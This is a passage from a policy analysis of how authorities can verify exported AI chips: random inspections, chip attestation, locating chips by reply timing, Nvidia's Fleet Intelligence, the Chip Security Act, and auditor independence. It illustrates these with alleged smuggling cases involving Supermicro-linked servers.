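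Errors in the registry could be a larger problem. If nobody had smuggled any chips but owners had thrown away 1% of the registered ones without reporting it, a year's 460 checks would find about five missing, the same number that BIS would expect if smugglers had taken 10,000. BIS would have to investigate each missing chip to learn whether it had been smuggled, and it already has more leads than it can handle. Requiring owners to hand in broken chips would help, because they could no longer account for a missing chip by saying they had thrown it away.

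CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips, as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. This would save effort but weaken the scheme against the other large smuggling route that Grunewald and Aird consider plausible, in which many shell companies each place small orders with distributors. To counter this, BIS would have to add up the purchases of connected companies before exempting an order.

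Mailing in chips has also become less practical. Schneider and colleagues noted in 2023 that the chips could usually fit in a shoebox, but some are now built into servers the size of a refrigerator. BIS would have to inspect those chips on site or find a reliable way to check them remotely. The random draw and the arithmetic would stay the same.

### When the host government must agree

American officers usually can't keep the date of an inspection in another country secret, because they need permission to enter. A host government that wants to protect a company can delay the visit or warn the company. However, inspectors can still keep other details of the inspection secret.

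An operator who knows when officers will arrive still doesn't know which chips they will ask to see. Suppose a data centre should hold 5,000 chips and 250 are missing. An officer who picks 60 serial numbers at random after she arrives has about a 95% chance of choosing at least one missing chip. To be sure of passing, the operator would have to replace all 250 before she came, or have fakes good enough to fool her. The proposed mail-in deadline is similar because the owner learns which chip BIS wants but has little time to retrieve it.

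The United States could also get consent to inspections before the chips leave the country. A buyer could agree to short-notice checks as a condition of the licence, and its government could permit all such checks in a single agreement. The United States would have the most bargaining power then, because it could still block the shipment. If the buyer or its government later refused a check, BIS could treat the refusal as it would a missing chip and suspend further exports. Because BIS's budget limits how many checks it can make, CNAS also suggests encouraging key countries, such as Malaysia and Singapore, to run their own. Local inspectors would not need a foreign government's consent, though they might be more likely to warn a favoured company.

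Inspectors who wait until they arrive to choose which serial numbers to check still can't detect forbidden computing this way, because all the chips may be present even if the operator has misused them. They would need evidence of what the chips were doing before the operator received warning of the inspection.

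## Checking that the chips are genuine and where they should be

A server can carry the serial number an inspector picked at random and still be a fake. Prosecutors in a 2026 American criminal case have described such fakes in unusual detail. Some simple tests, such as plugging a server in, would probably have exposed them. A more reliable test is to request a signature that only the genuine chip can produce. The inspector can also time the reply to estimate the chip's location from another country.

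### The charges against three people linked to Supermicro

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three arranged for an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That company allegedly used a logistics firm to repack servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China without a licence. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

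Supermicro's compliance staff had doubts, and as the orders grew they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases so that the buyer would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it had bought.

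The real servers had already left for China, so the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer claimed to store the real ones. Some of the replicas stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026) reports that the auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense, and that Sun allegedly sent the auditor photos and videos of the replicas instead. In December 2025 the Commerce Department came to carry out a post-shipment verification. To prepare some of the same replicas for it, Sun and another broker allegedly used the hairdryer mentioned earlier to move labels and serial-number stickers, while surveillance cameras recorded them. The Information had already reported in December 2024 that a Supermicro customer had put duplicates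 of its servers' serial numbers on other machines before an inspection.

Sun has pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and to obstructing justice, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, which relays a Reuters report. The court plans to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, so the accusations against both remain unproven.

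Supermicro is not a defendant. The company called the alleged conduct a breach of its policies in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and its chief executive later told investors that Supermicro was a victim, according to Fortune (2026). In August, the company said an independent investigation had found that its current senior managers did not know of the arrangement, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*.

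The Justice Department has not said what exposed the scheme. It credits the FBI, BIS and its own lawyers with the investigation, but has not explained whose cameras filmed the relabelling, when investigators obtained the footage, or whether the Commerce officials accepted the replicas as real. We therefore cannot tell whether the December visit was a success or a failure for end-use checks. The charges came three months after the visit, whereas BIS cases generally take four to five years, so investigators were probably suspicious before anyone entered the warehouse. The compliance staff's audits are easier to interpret. The staff chose the right customer to audit, but the alleged deception worked at the next step, when someone had to recognise what was in the boxes.

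### Testing a server on the spot

If every server in a warehouse is a replica, an inspector needs to test only one, provided the test can tell a replica from a genuine server. Reading the label is a weak test because heat softens the glue, so someone could move a label from a genuine server to a replica.

A tamper-evident seal is better evidence than a label because it breaks or leaves a mark when somebody removes it. The manufacturer can photograph a random pattern in each seal, such as scattered flecks of metal, so that an inspector can check the seal against the photograph. But engineers have to open servers to replace broken parts, and whoever reseals a server could first swap what is inside. Seals therefore work best on servers still in transit or storage, where the replicas allegedly were.

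Switching the server on would have exposed any non-working replica. This takes some preparation, because a working AI server can draw about 10 kilowatts, several times as much as a household oven, and a warehouse may not have suitable outlets. But a server starting up without a workload draws much less than its maximum, and the inspector needs to start only a few. If a buyer says that none of its $300,000 servers can be switched on anywhere, the inspector has good reason to return.

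A smuggler could respond by putting the real label on an older or cheaper server that does work. The inspector could then ask the machine's software for its model and serial number, but whoever controls the software can make it display anything. Attestation avoids this problem because the chip itself signs the reply. During manufacture, each chip receives a secret number called a private key, which should never leave it. The manufacturer also issues a certificate, which links that particular chip to a public key that anyone can use to check its signatures. The test then has four steps:

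1. The inspector chooses a server and sends its chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, together with a summary of the low-level software it is running.
3. The inspector's computer uses the certificate to check the signature, and checks that the certificate really came from the manufacturer.
4. The inspector compares the chip's identity with the label, the invoice and the export licence.

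The random number prevents anyone from passing the check by replaying a recording of an earlier genuine reply. A replica can't reply because it has no key, and a different chip with a copied label would reply under its own identity. Nvidia's version also compares the chip's low-level software with a list of approved versions, according to *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* on the Russian site ServerNews. This makes it harder to install altered software that misuses the key.

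A small computer hidden in the replica could still forward the random number over the internet to the real chip in China and return that chip's valid signature. An inspector in the building can largely prevent this by first disconnecting the server from every network, and a remote inspector can detect it by measuring how long the reply takes.

The table shows how each test would perform against three kinds of deception, assuming the smuggler has not also forged the seal or stolen a key.

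| Test | Non-working replica with a real label | Working server with a copied serial number | Genuine server that the owner moves a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the label | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Checking a factory seal | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Switching it on | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Signed reply, with the network disconnected | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Timed and signed replies every day | Fails | Fails | Fails after the move |

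### Comparing purchases with electricity and other records

Prosecutors allege that the defendants and the buyer's executives prepared false documents naming the buyer as the final user. Comparing these documents with one another would have revealed little, since the same people could make them agree. An auditor learns more by comparing records from parties that have no reason to cooperate with one another. The manufacturer knows which serial numbers it shipped, the shipping company knows the number and weight of the boxes, customs officers in the buyer's country may have a record of the goods leaving again, and the buyer's landlord knows how much space and power it rents.

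Comparing a buyer's purchases with its electricity supply is particularly useful because AI servers need so much power. Suppose the $2.5 billion went on servers at $300,000 each. That would buy about 8,300 servers, which at 10 kilowatts each would need about 83 megawatts, or about 108 megawatts if cooling and other equipment add 30%. A buyer that could show only 5 megawatts for the servers themselves would have had enough to run about 500 of them, or 6%.

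These assumptions are uncertain. If a server costs $540,000, roughly the price in the Taiwanese case, the same money buys about 4,600 servers, which need 46 megawatts. If a server costs $300,000 and draws 14 kilowatts, which is reasonable for newer models, the same money buys servers that need 117 megawatts. But on any of these assumptions, a buyer that had installed the servers would need tens of megawatts, so even a rough calculation would show whether a warehouse and a small server room could be the whole operation. Speed is informative too. The servers worth $510 million that allegedly went to China within a few weeks would have needed about 17 megawatts, and few companies can find that much new capacity in less than a month.

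The allegedly false leases suggest that somebody expected this question. A lease supplied by the buyer is another document the buyer could forge, so an auditor should ask the landlord directly. Preferably, she should also ask the electricity company how much power the building uses, because a building can have a large connection and use very little of it. Running at a full 83 megawatts for a year would use about 730 million kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents each, the bill would be about $73 million, which is hard to fake even with the supplier's cooperation.

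The case of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed shows how such a comparison might begin. Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia as Chinese chip*. The article also cites research by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, linking Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. On the assumptions above, that money would buy about 15,300 servers needing 153 megawatts, more than twice what the landlord reassigned. The gap alone is not evidence of smuggling, because Megaspeed may have rented space elsewhere and the purchases may have included other equipment. The company denies any wrongdoing. Because of this gap, an auditor would ask Megaspeed for its other leases and then call those landlords.

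The comparison works much better for large diversions than for small ones. A company that sent 80% of its servers to China would need only a fifth of the expected power, which would be strong evidence that something was wrong. One that sent 10% would still need 90% of the expected power, and an auditor could not distinguish that shortfall from ordinary variation in how hard customers use the machines. A busy data centre full of somebody else's servers would also pass, so drawing enough power shows only that the buyer could have installed what it bought.

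### Locating a chip by timing its reply

A signed reply proves which chip produced it but not where the chip is. The time the reply takes to arrive limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond.

The check starts with a trusted server at a known place, which inspectors often call a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. If the whole exchange takes 1 millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 100 kilometres. In general,

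greatest possible distance = 200 km × (reply time − signing time) / 2

with both times in milliseconds. A dishonest operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive before the signal has had time to travel. He can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one leaves its location open. (The limit assumes fibre. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, so a determined smuggler with his own radio link could stretch the 100 kilometres to 150.)

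Estimating a chip's distance from a landmark by timing its signals is much harder to fool than using internet addresses, as websites do to guess a visitor's country. A smuggler can appear to be in Singapore by routing traffic through a computer there, but the detour adds time and makes a chip in China look even farther from the landmark.

#### Signing time and where to put the servers

The landmark must also subtract the time the chip takes to produce a signature. Suppose a chip needs at least 20 milliseconds to sign and the reply arrives after 22. The signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. If the chip could sign in 15 milliseconds, the true limit would be 700 kilometres. The system must therefore use the chip's fastest possible signing time, not its average, and engineers have to measure that minimum for each model.

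The landmark often doesn't need to be very close. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 20 milliseconds to go there and back through fibre. If a signal from Singapore spends less than 10 milliseconds travelling to a chip and back, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A single landmark in Singapore could therefore rule this out for chips in data centres there and in neighbouring Johor, Malaysia.

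Checking locations is harder in Vietnam because Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border and more than 2,000 from Singapore, so the Singapore landmark couldn't distinguish a chip in Hanoi from one in southern China. Inspectors would need a landmark in Hanoi and would have to require travel times of little more than a millisecond. Several landmarks can narrow down the position, since each gives a circle and the chip must be inside all of them. The operator must not control a landmark or the network clock it uses, because he could then report any delay.

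#### Slow networks and false alarms

An internet message between two nearby buildings may go through another city or wait in a queue behind other traffic. A data centre with a bad connection can therefore look as if it were a thousand kilometres away, even when it is where its owner says it is.

Suppose a system monitors 100,000 chips, of which 100 are in China, and 1% of the honestly placed chips fail the check in a given week because of network problems. The agency would receive about 1,100 alarms that week, and about one in 11 would concern a diverted chip. Sending an officer to investigate every alarm would require more than half as many checks in that one week as the 1,840 end-use checks BIS now does in a year.

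Some of these alarms are easy to remove. Congestion delays some messages more than others, so the landmark can send a hundred challenges and keep the fastest reply. Network faults tend to affect a whole building at once. If the 999 innocent failures all come from ten data centres, the agency has ten problems to investigate, and it can ask those operators to improve their connections or put a landmark nearby. A cluster of chips that fails the check in a data centre where the other chips reply promptly deserves more attention.

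#### Chips that never reply

The new owner of a diverted chip can avoid sending a slow reply by keeping the chip off the internet or never installing the software that answers the landmark. Avellar notes that timing checks reveal little about chips in shipping or storage before deployment. Replicas in a warehouse would have sent no reply, but neither would real servers still in their boxes.

A missing report from a chip is evidence only if a rule sets when the chip must report. A licence could require every chip to report within, say, 60 days of delivery and once a week after that, with any exceptions agreed in advance. The agency would then treat a chip that misses a deadline like one that fails to arrive in CNAS's mail-in scheme. As in that scheme, owners would have to hand in broken chips, because at CNAS's failure rate about 5,000 of every 100,000 chips would break and stop reporting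 each year.

Even a 60-day deadline would not stop a smuggler who moves $510 million worth of servers within a few weeks. But in a longer scheme, the deadline for the first shipment would arrive while the buyer was still placing orders, and the manufacturer could refuse to send more. Such a rule might have stopped most of the later sales in the alleged Supermicro scheme, which ran for more than a year.

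#### Stolen keys and private data

The method also depends on the private keys remaining secret. A smuggler who extracted the key from one chip could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would then respond in place of the chip in China. If each extraction took a laboratory and several days, this would be impractical for hiding thousands of chips. A flaw that let him extract keys through software would be far more serious, because he could use it on every chip of that model. The manufacturer's signing key needs the most protection, because a thief could use it to certify chips that do not exist.

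Data-centre operators may have a legitimate objection to constant monitoring, because records of power use and workload can reveal how busy they and their customers are. Locating a chip requires none of this. The landmark needs only a random number, a signature and a time, and a system that collected nothing else would be easier for a foreign buyer to accept. (Such a system also can't show who is renting the chip.)

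### What remote checks save compared with video and visits

A computer that sends one challenge a second can check 100,000 chips in about 28 hours. BIS's officers abroad each make roughly 135 visits a year. Building the remote system, protecting its keys and investigating its alarms all cost money, but checking another chip costs almost nothing.

Video falls between the two in cost because one auditor can look at sites in several countries on the same day without travelling. Its weakness is that the operator holds the camera. The photos and videos that Sun allegedly sent to the absent auditor showed real objects in a real warehouse, and Avellar points out that a smuggler can now use AI to fake a video feed. An auditor who directs the camera live can do better by choosing a serial number during the call and asking the operator to start that server. She still has to trust the picture from the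 operator's equipment, unless she also sends the chip a random number and receives a valid, fast reply.

A visitor can do things that neither remote method can, such as opening boxes of chips that have never been connected to a network, looking behind the racks and talking to staff away from their managers. Visits are therefore most valuable for chips in storage, where timing does not work at all. If the visitor only reads labels, the visit provides little of this value but costs the government just as much in travel.

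### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built software to estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, and was demonstrating it privately in December 2025, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. An Nvidia official said it was about as accurate as other internet-based services, which suggests that it could identify the country a chip is in but perhaps not the building. Customers could choose whether to install it.

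NVIDIA (2026) announced in May that the product, Fleet Intelligence, was generally available. The company presented it mainly as a way for data-centre operators to find overheating, faulty or idle chips. The operator installs a small program on each server, and the program sends measurements to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can see what it collects. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the program can't switch chips off or change how they behave. Jacobs also points out that the tool is unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators can decline to use it.

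Nvidia has since made the tool less optional. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia first told cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Then, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and would help customers prove the identity and location of their hardware in BIS audits, according to Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips en centros* (2026). The company will also continue its own visits to customers after shipment.

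Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows when the announced requirement will start, which generations of chips it will cover or what will happen to a company that refuses. Nvidia could stop supplying such a company, but it has not committed to doing so.

Even if all 100,000 chips were abroad, the tool would cover less than 10% of the controlled chips there. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about a million were abroad, and the number must be much higher now. Some of the 100,000 may be in the United States, since one of the tool's early users was the American cloud company Lambda. The tool probably covers an even smaller share of violators' chips, because companies with something to hide were unlikely to volunteer for monitoring. Making the tool compulsory should raise both shares, although a front company that claims to be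 buying servers for its own use might fall outside the requirement.

Coverage also varies by chip model. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool runs on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers attestation, a signed proof of a chip's identity, only on the last two. The Supermicro indictment lists B200, H100 and H200 chips. The B200 is a Blackwell chip and the other two are Hoppers, so attestation would have been available only for the B200. Nvidia was looking at options for its older chips in late 2025.

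It is also unclear how the tool will establish a location during an audit. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), relaying The Register, describes a combination of a factory-set certificate, signed measurements and network delay. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not specified the method. The method matters because a server's owner controls most of the software on it. If a program on the server measures the delay, the owner may be able to alter the figure before the chip signs it, but if Nvidia's computers measure it, the owner can only make the delay longer.

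BIS would need to know which chips are missing as well as which are present. The tool shows only the chips that an operator has enrolled, so an operator who bought 1,000 and enrolled 800 would have a flawless record for those 800. Somebody has to compare the enrolled chips with sales records and ask about the other 200. Nvidia and the server makers could do this, but Tom's Hardware reported before the November announcement that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. If customers decide what BIS sees during an audit, the tool will be poor at exposing incomplete accounts, even though it can confirm honest ones well.

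The value of Nvidia's visits also depends on whether its staff tested the chips or read the labels. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had studied Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia chips and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making such checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a few days after the Supermicro charges. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and Commerce would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

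The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to*, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker who had to approve its inclusion. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for more than half a century.

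Supporters argue that China's AI industry depends heavily on American chips and that the current system doesn't keep track of them after export. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited the charges over servers worth billions of dollars as a reason to pass the bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants any chip that leaves the country "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The Supermicro case strongly supports this argument, since the alleged diversion ran for more than a year and auditors who visited the buyer's warehouse saw replicas.

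An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, because Nvidia is about to require its own customers to use such a tool. Nvidia had also privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who backs the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. The objection that tracking is untested is still fair. Nvidia's figure of 100,000 chips shows that the software runs, but the company has not published how often it raises false alarms or how it performs against someone trying to deceive it.

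A commercial worry is that foreign buyers will distrust chips that report to an American company. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain backdoors, hidden ways for outsiders to get past a chip's security. Nvidia strongly denies that they do, and software experts say the company could build location checks without weakening security, according to Republic World. A check that only signs a random number would be easier to defend than one that also sends Nvidia a stream of performance data.

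Other critics think the bill is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal expertise, examines the text that the House committee passed. Commerce would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the main requirement, which would apply "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman thinks a year is far too long. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, exporters might ship chips without any mechanism until the end of 2027.

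Rehman's other criticism is more serious. The committee's text allows a "chip security mechanism" to be software, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's premises. Commerce would choose among the options. Rehman points out that the text doesn't require these audits to be random or unannounced. It also doesn't require the auditor to switch anything on. Eastland reports that the final version changed little and still allows either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If Commerce chose inventories and did not specify how to test the chips, an exporter could comply by sending someone to a warehouse to read serial numbers off boxes.

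## Who pays and checks the auditor

If exporters can comply with the Chip Security Act by auditing their customers, somebody has to choose and pay the auditors. An auditor who depends on the audited company for work has a reason to report what that company wants. Suppose an auditing firm expects to earn $20,000 a year from a client for ten years. Reporting missing chips could cost the firm that $200,000, and other clients might leave when they heard about it. The firm would lose nothing by filing a false report unless somebody checked. A seller that inspects its own customers has a similar conflict of interest, because it may lose the next order if it finds a violation.

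### An experiment with pollution auditors

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some readings.

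Gujarat already had rules against this. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. A lottery kept 240 of them under the old system and moved 233 to a new one, which made four changes:

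1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
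4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

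Plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

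Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. The worst polluters therefore had reason to fear honest reports. Those reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

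### Which of the four changes worked

The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a package. It can't show how much each contributed, because every plant under the new system received all four and the sample was too small to test them separately.

Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The new system attracting better auditors can't explain that difference. Having more money can't explain it either, since the extra income belonged to the same firm whichever plant it was auditing.

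The evidence for accuracy bonuses is weaker but encouraging. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling steadily but jumped when the bonuses began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. The bonuses were not assigned at random, so another change at the same time could explain the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that repeat checks mattered by themselves. After engineers rechecked one of an auditor's plants under the old system, that auditor's reports on other plants under that system became more accurate.

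Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat checks. If nobody repeated the readings, a randomly assigned auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. An agency that copied only the cheapest part would therefore be taking a risk that no one can estimate from the experiment.

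### Familiar auditors and auditors whom the supplier pays

Research on factory audits suggests other ways to get fuller reports. Many large companies hire auditors to check that their suppliers obey rules on child labour, safety and working hours. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits of almost 6,000 suppliers, all done by one large auditing firm.

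Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. Short and colleagues expected returning auditors to report less because they tend to look where they looked last time and can become friendly with the managers.

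This study counted only the violations that auditors reported, and auditors were not assigned at random. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might, for example, have better conditions to begin with. But the finding about payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which makes it more convincing.

Experience still helps auditors, despite the finding on familiarity. Managers at the auditing firm told Short and colleagues that experience teaches auditors tricks, such as how to detect child labour on a day when the children are absent. An AI chip auditor would benefit from having seen many data centres, but should visit each one only once in several years.

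An independent auditor can also be fooled. In 2012, auditors certified a Pakistani factory weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits. *Ethical Audits and the Supply Chains of Global Corporations*, a University of Sheffield briefing based on interviews, reports that deception in such audits is widespread and that the companies that commission them know about it.

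### When the seller does the checking

The companies that sell AI chips are responsible for many of the checks on them. GZERO Media reports that local salespeople often carry out these checks, which is consistent with an indictment that prosecutors in the Taiwanese city of Keelung filed on 24 August 2026. According to UDN's summary of the indictment, *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人*, anyone ordering eight or more advanced servers had to admit sales and technical staff from both Nvidia and Supermicro for an on-site check. The indictment also supports the claim that inspectors conspired with smugglers, since five of the accused allegedly took part in one of these checks.

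The buyer was a small Taiwanese company that ordered 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Prosecutors allege that a Supermicro sales manager explained the review process to the buyer so that it could prepare the right documents. They also allege that a distributor advanced the money so that Supermicro would not examine where the buyer's funds came from. The buyer declared that it would use the servers itself, in space it was renting at a Taiwanese data centre.

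Nvidia and Supermicro staff visited the data centre on 10 September 2025. The accused allegedly presented a price quotation as a lease and hid that the space could not hold 130 servers. 張 reports in *輝達高階主管涉案* that the space lacked enough power, server racks and network capacity. Some of the visiting employees did not know about the scheme. But prosecutors say that an Nvidia manager knew the lease was false, concealed this from his colleagues, and pressed Nvidia to approve the sale before the review was complete.

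Supermicro delivered the servers in stages. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports that the first 66 had all left Taiwan by 12 February 2026, yet Supermicro delivered another 64 in March. If someone had gone back to the data centre in late February and asked to see the first 66, they would have found them all gone. That one visit could have stopped the March delivery, which was almost half the order.

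The sellers' check failed. Taiwan's coastguard discovered the scheme by chance while investigating drug smuggling, according to UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣*. Customs officers also became suspicious of the last 56 servers and demanded an export permit, so those servers never left Taiwan. Supermicro told AP that its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrests of its two employees.

A salesperson is a poor choice of inspector because stopping a sale means losing the bonus on it. The buyer's managers allegedly made about $21.2 million from reselling the 74 servers, or $287,000 per server, while the two Supermicro employees allegedly received sales bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000. One of the two employees allegedly learned that the servers were going to China and took a share of the profit instead of reporting it.

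No court has ruled on these allegations. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that eight people face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and a ninth is accused of taking money from the distributor. The distributor's general manager has admitted the offence. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭* reports that the data-centre manager denied guilt at a hearing in November, saying his company was like a landlord and customers often move servers. Nvidia said its investigation found no sign that its employee knew people at other companies were allegedly diverting the servers, according to UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案輝達喊冤*.

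In this case, checking the lease with the landlord might not have exposed the deception, because the landlord's own project manager allegedly helped stage it and might have confirmed the lease. An auditor would have done better to measure the available power herself or ask the electricity company.

Sellers may also interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favour. US officials think Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer in the alleged $2.5 billion Supermicro scheme lacked the data-centre space for its purchases. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Some start-ups do buy servers before they have somewhere to put them, but a company that earns money from the sale should not be the only judge of whether a growth plan is believable.

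Nvidia also has few people to do this work. A New York Times investigation, republished in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, found that only about three dozen of the company's 42,000 employees worked on its US export compliance team. Nvidia now plans to appoint a chief compliance officer, according to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*. That could help if the officer can stop a sale and doesn't depend on the sales department for information.

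Sellers should still make their own checks. They know what their servers look like inside, and they can refuse the next delivery immediately, while a government may need years to bring a case. Their checks are useful for stopping a suspicious order early, but an independent party should make the final check.

### A proposal for licensed export auditors

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has proposed that private companies do this work under government supervision. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald describes a system in which the importer would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditing firm. BIS could make this a condition of a licence, or waive the exporter's licence requirement if the importer hired such a firm.

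For AI chips, the auditor would mainly verify the user's identity and check that nobody has moved the chips to a forbidden location. It would visit data centres at random, count the servers and examine a few more closely. It would report signs of a violation to BIS, and it could develop cheaper methods if BIS approved them. Accounting firms, companies that test and certify products, manufacturers and new specialist firms could apply.

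BIS would approve the auditors' inspection plans and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its plan. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that this oversight would take the equivalent of six to 14 full-time staff. A penalty for skipping visits wouldn't be enough, because an auditor could make every visit in the plan and still report whatever the importer wanted.

The proposal sets a rate of about 70 inspections a month for every million chips. Grunewald estimates that this would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if larger sites receive more visits. The chance is lower for small sites. The 130 servers in the Taiwanese order would contain 1,040 chips if each held eight. If inspectors chose the site for each visit at random, with a probability proportional to its number of chips, a site with that many chips would have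 about a 35% chance of being visited within six months. The inspector would then have to notice what the visitors in September 2025 allegedly missed or concealed.

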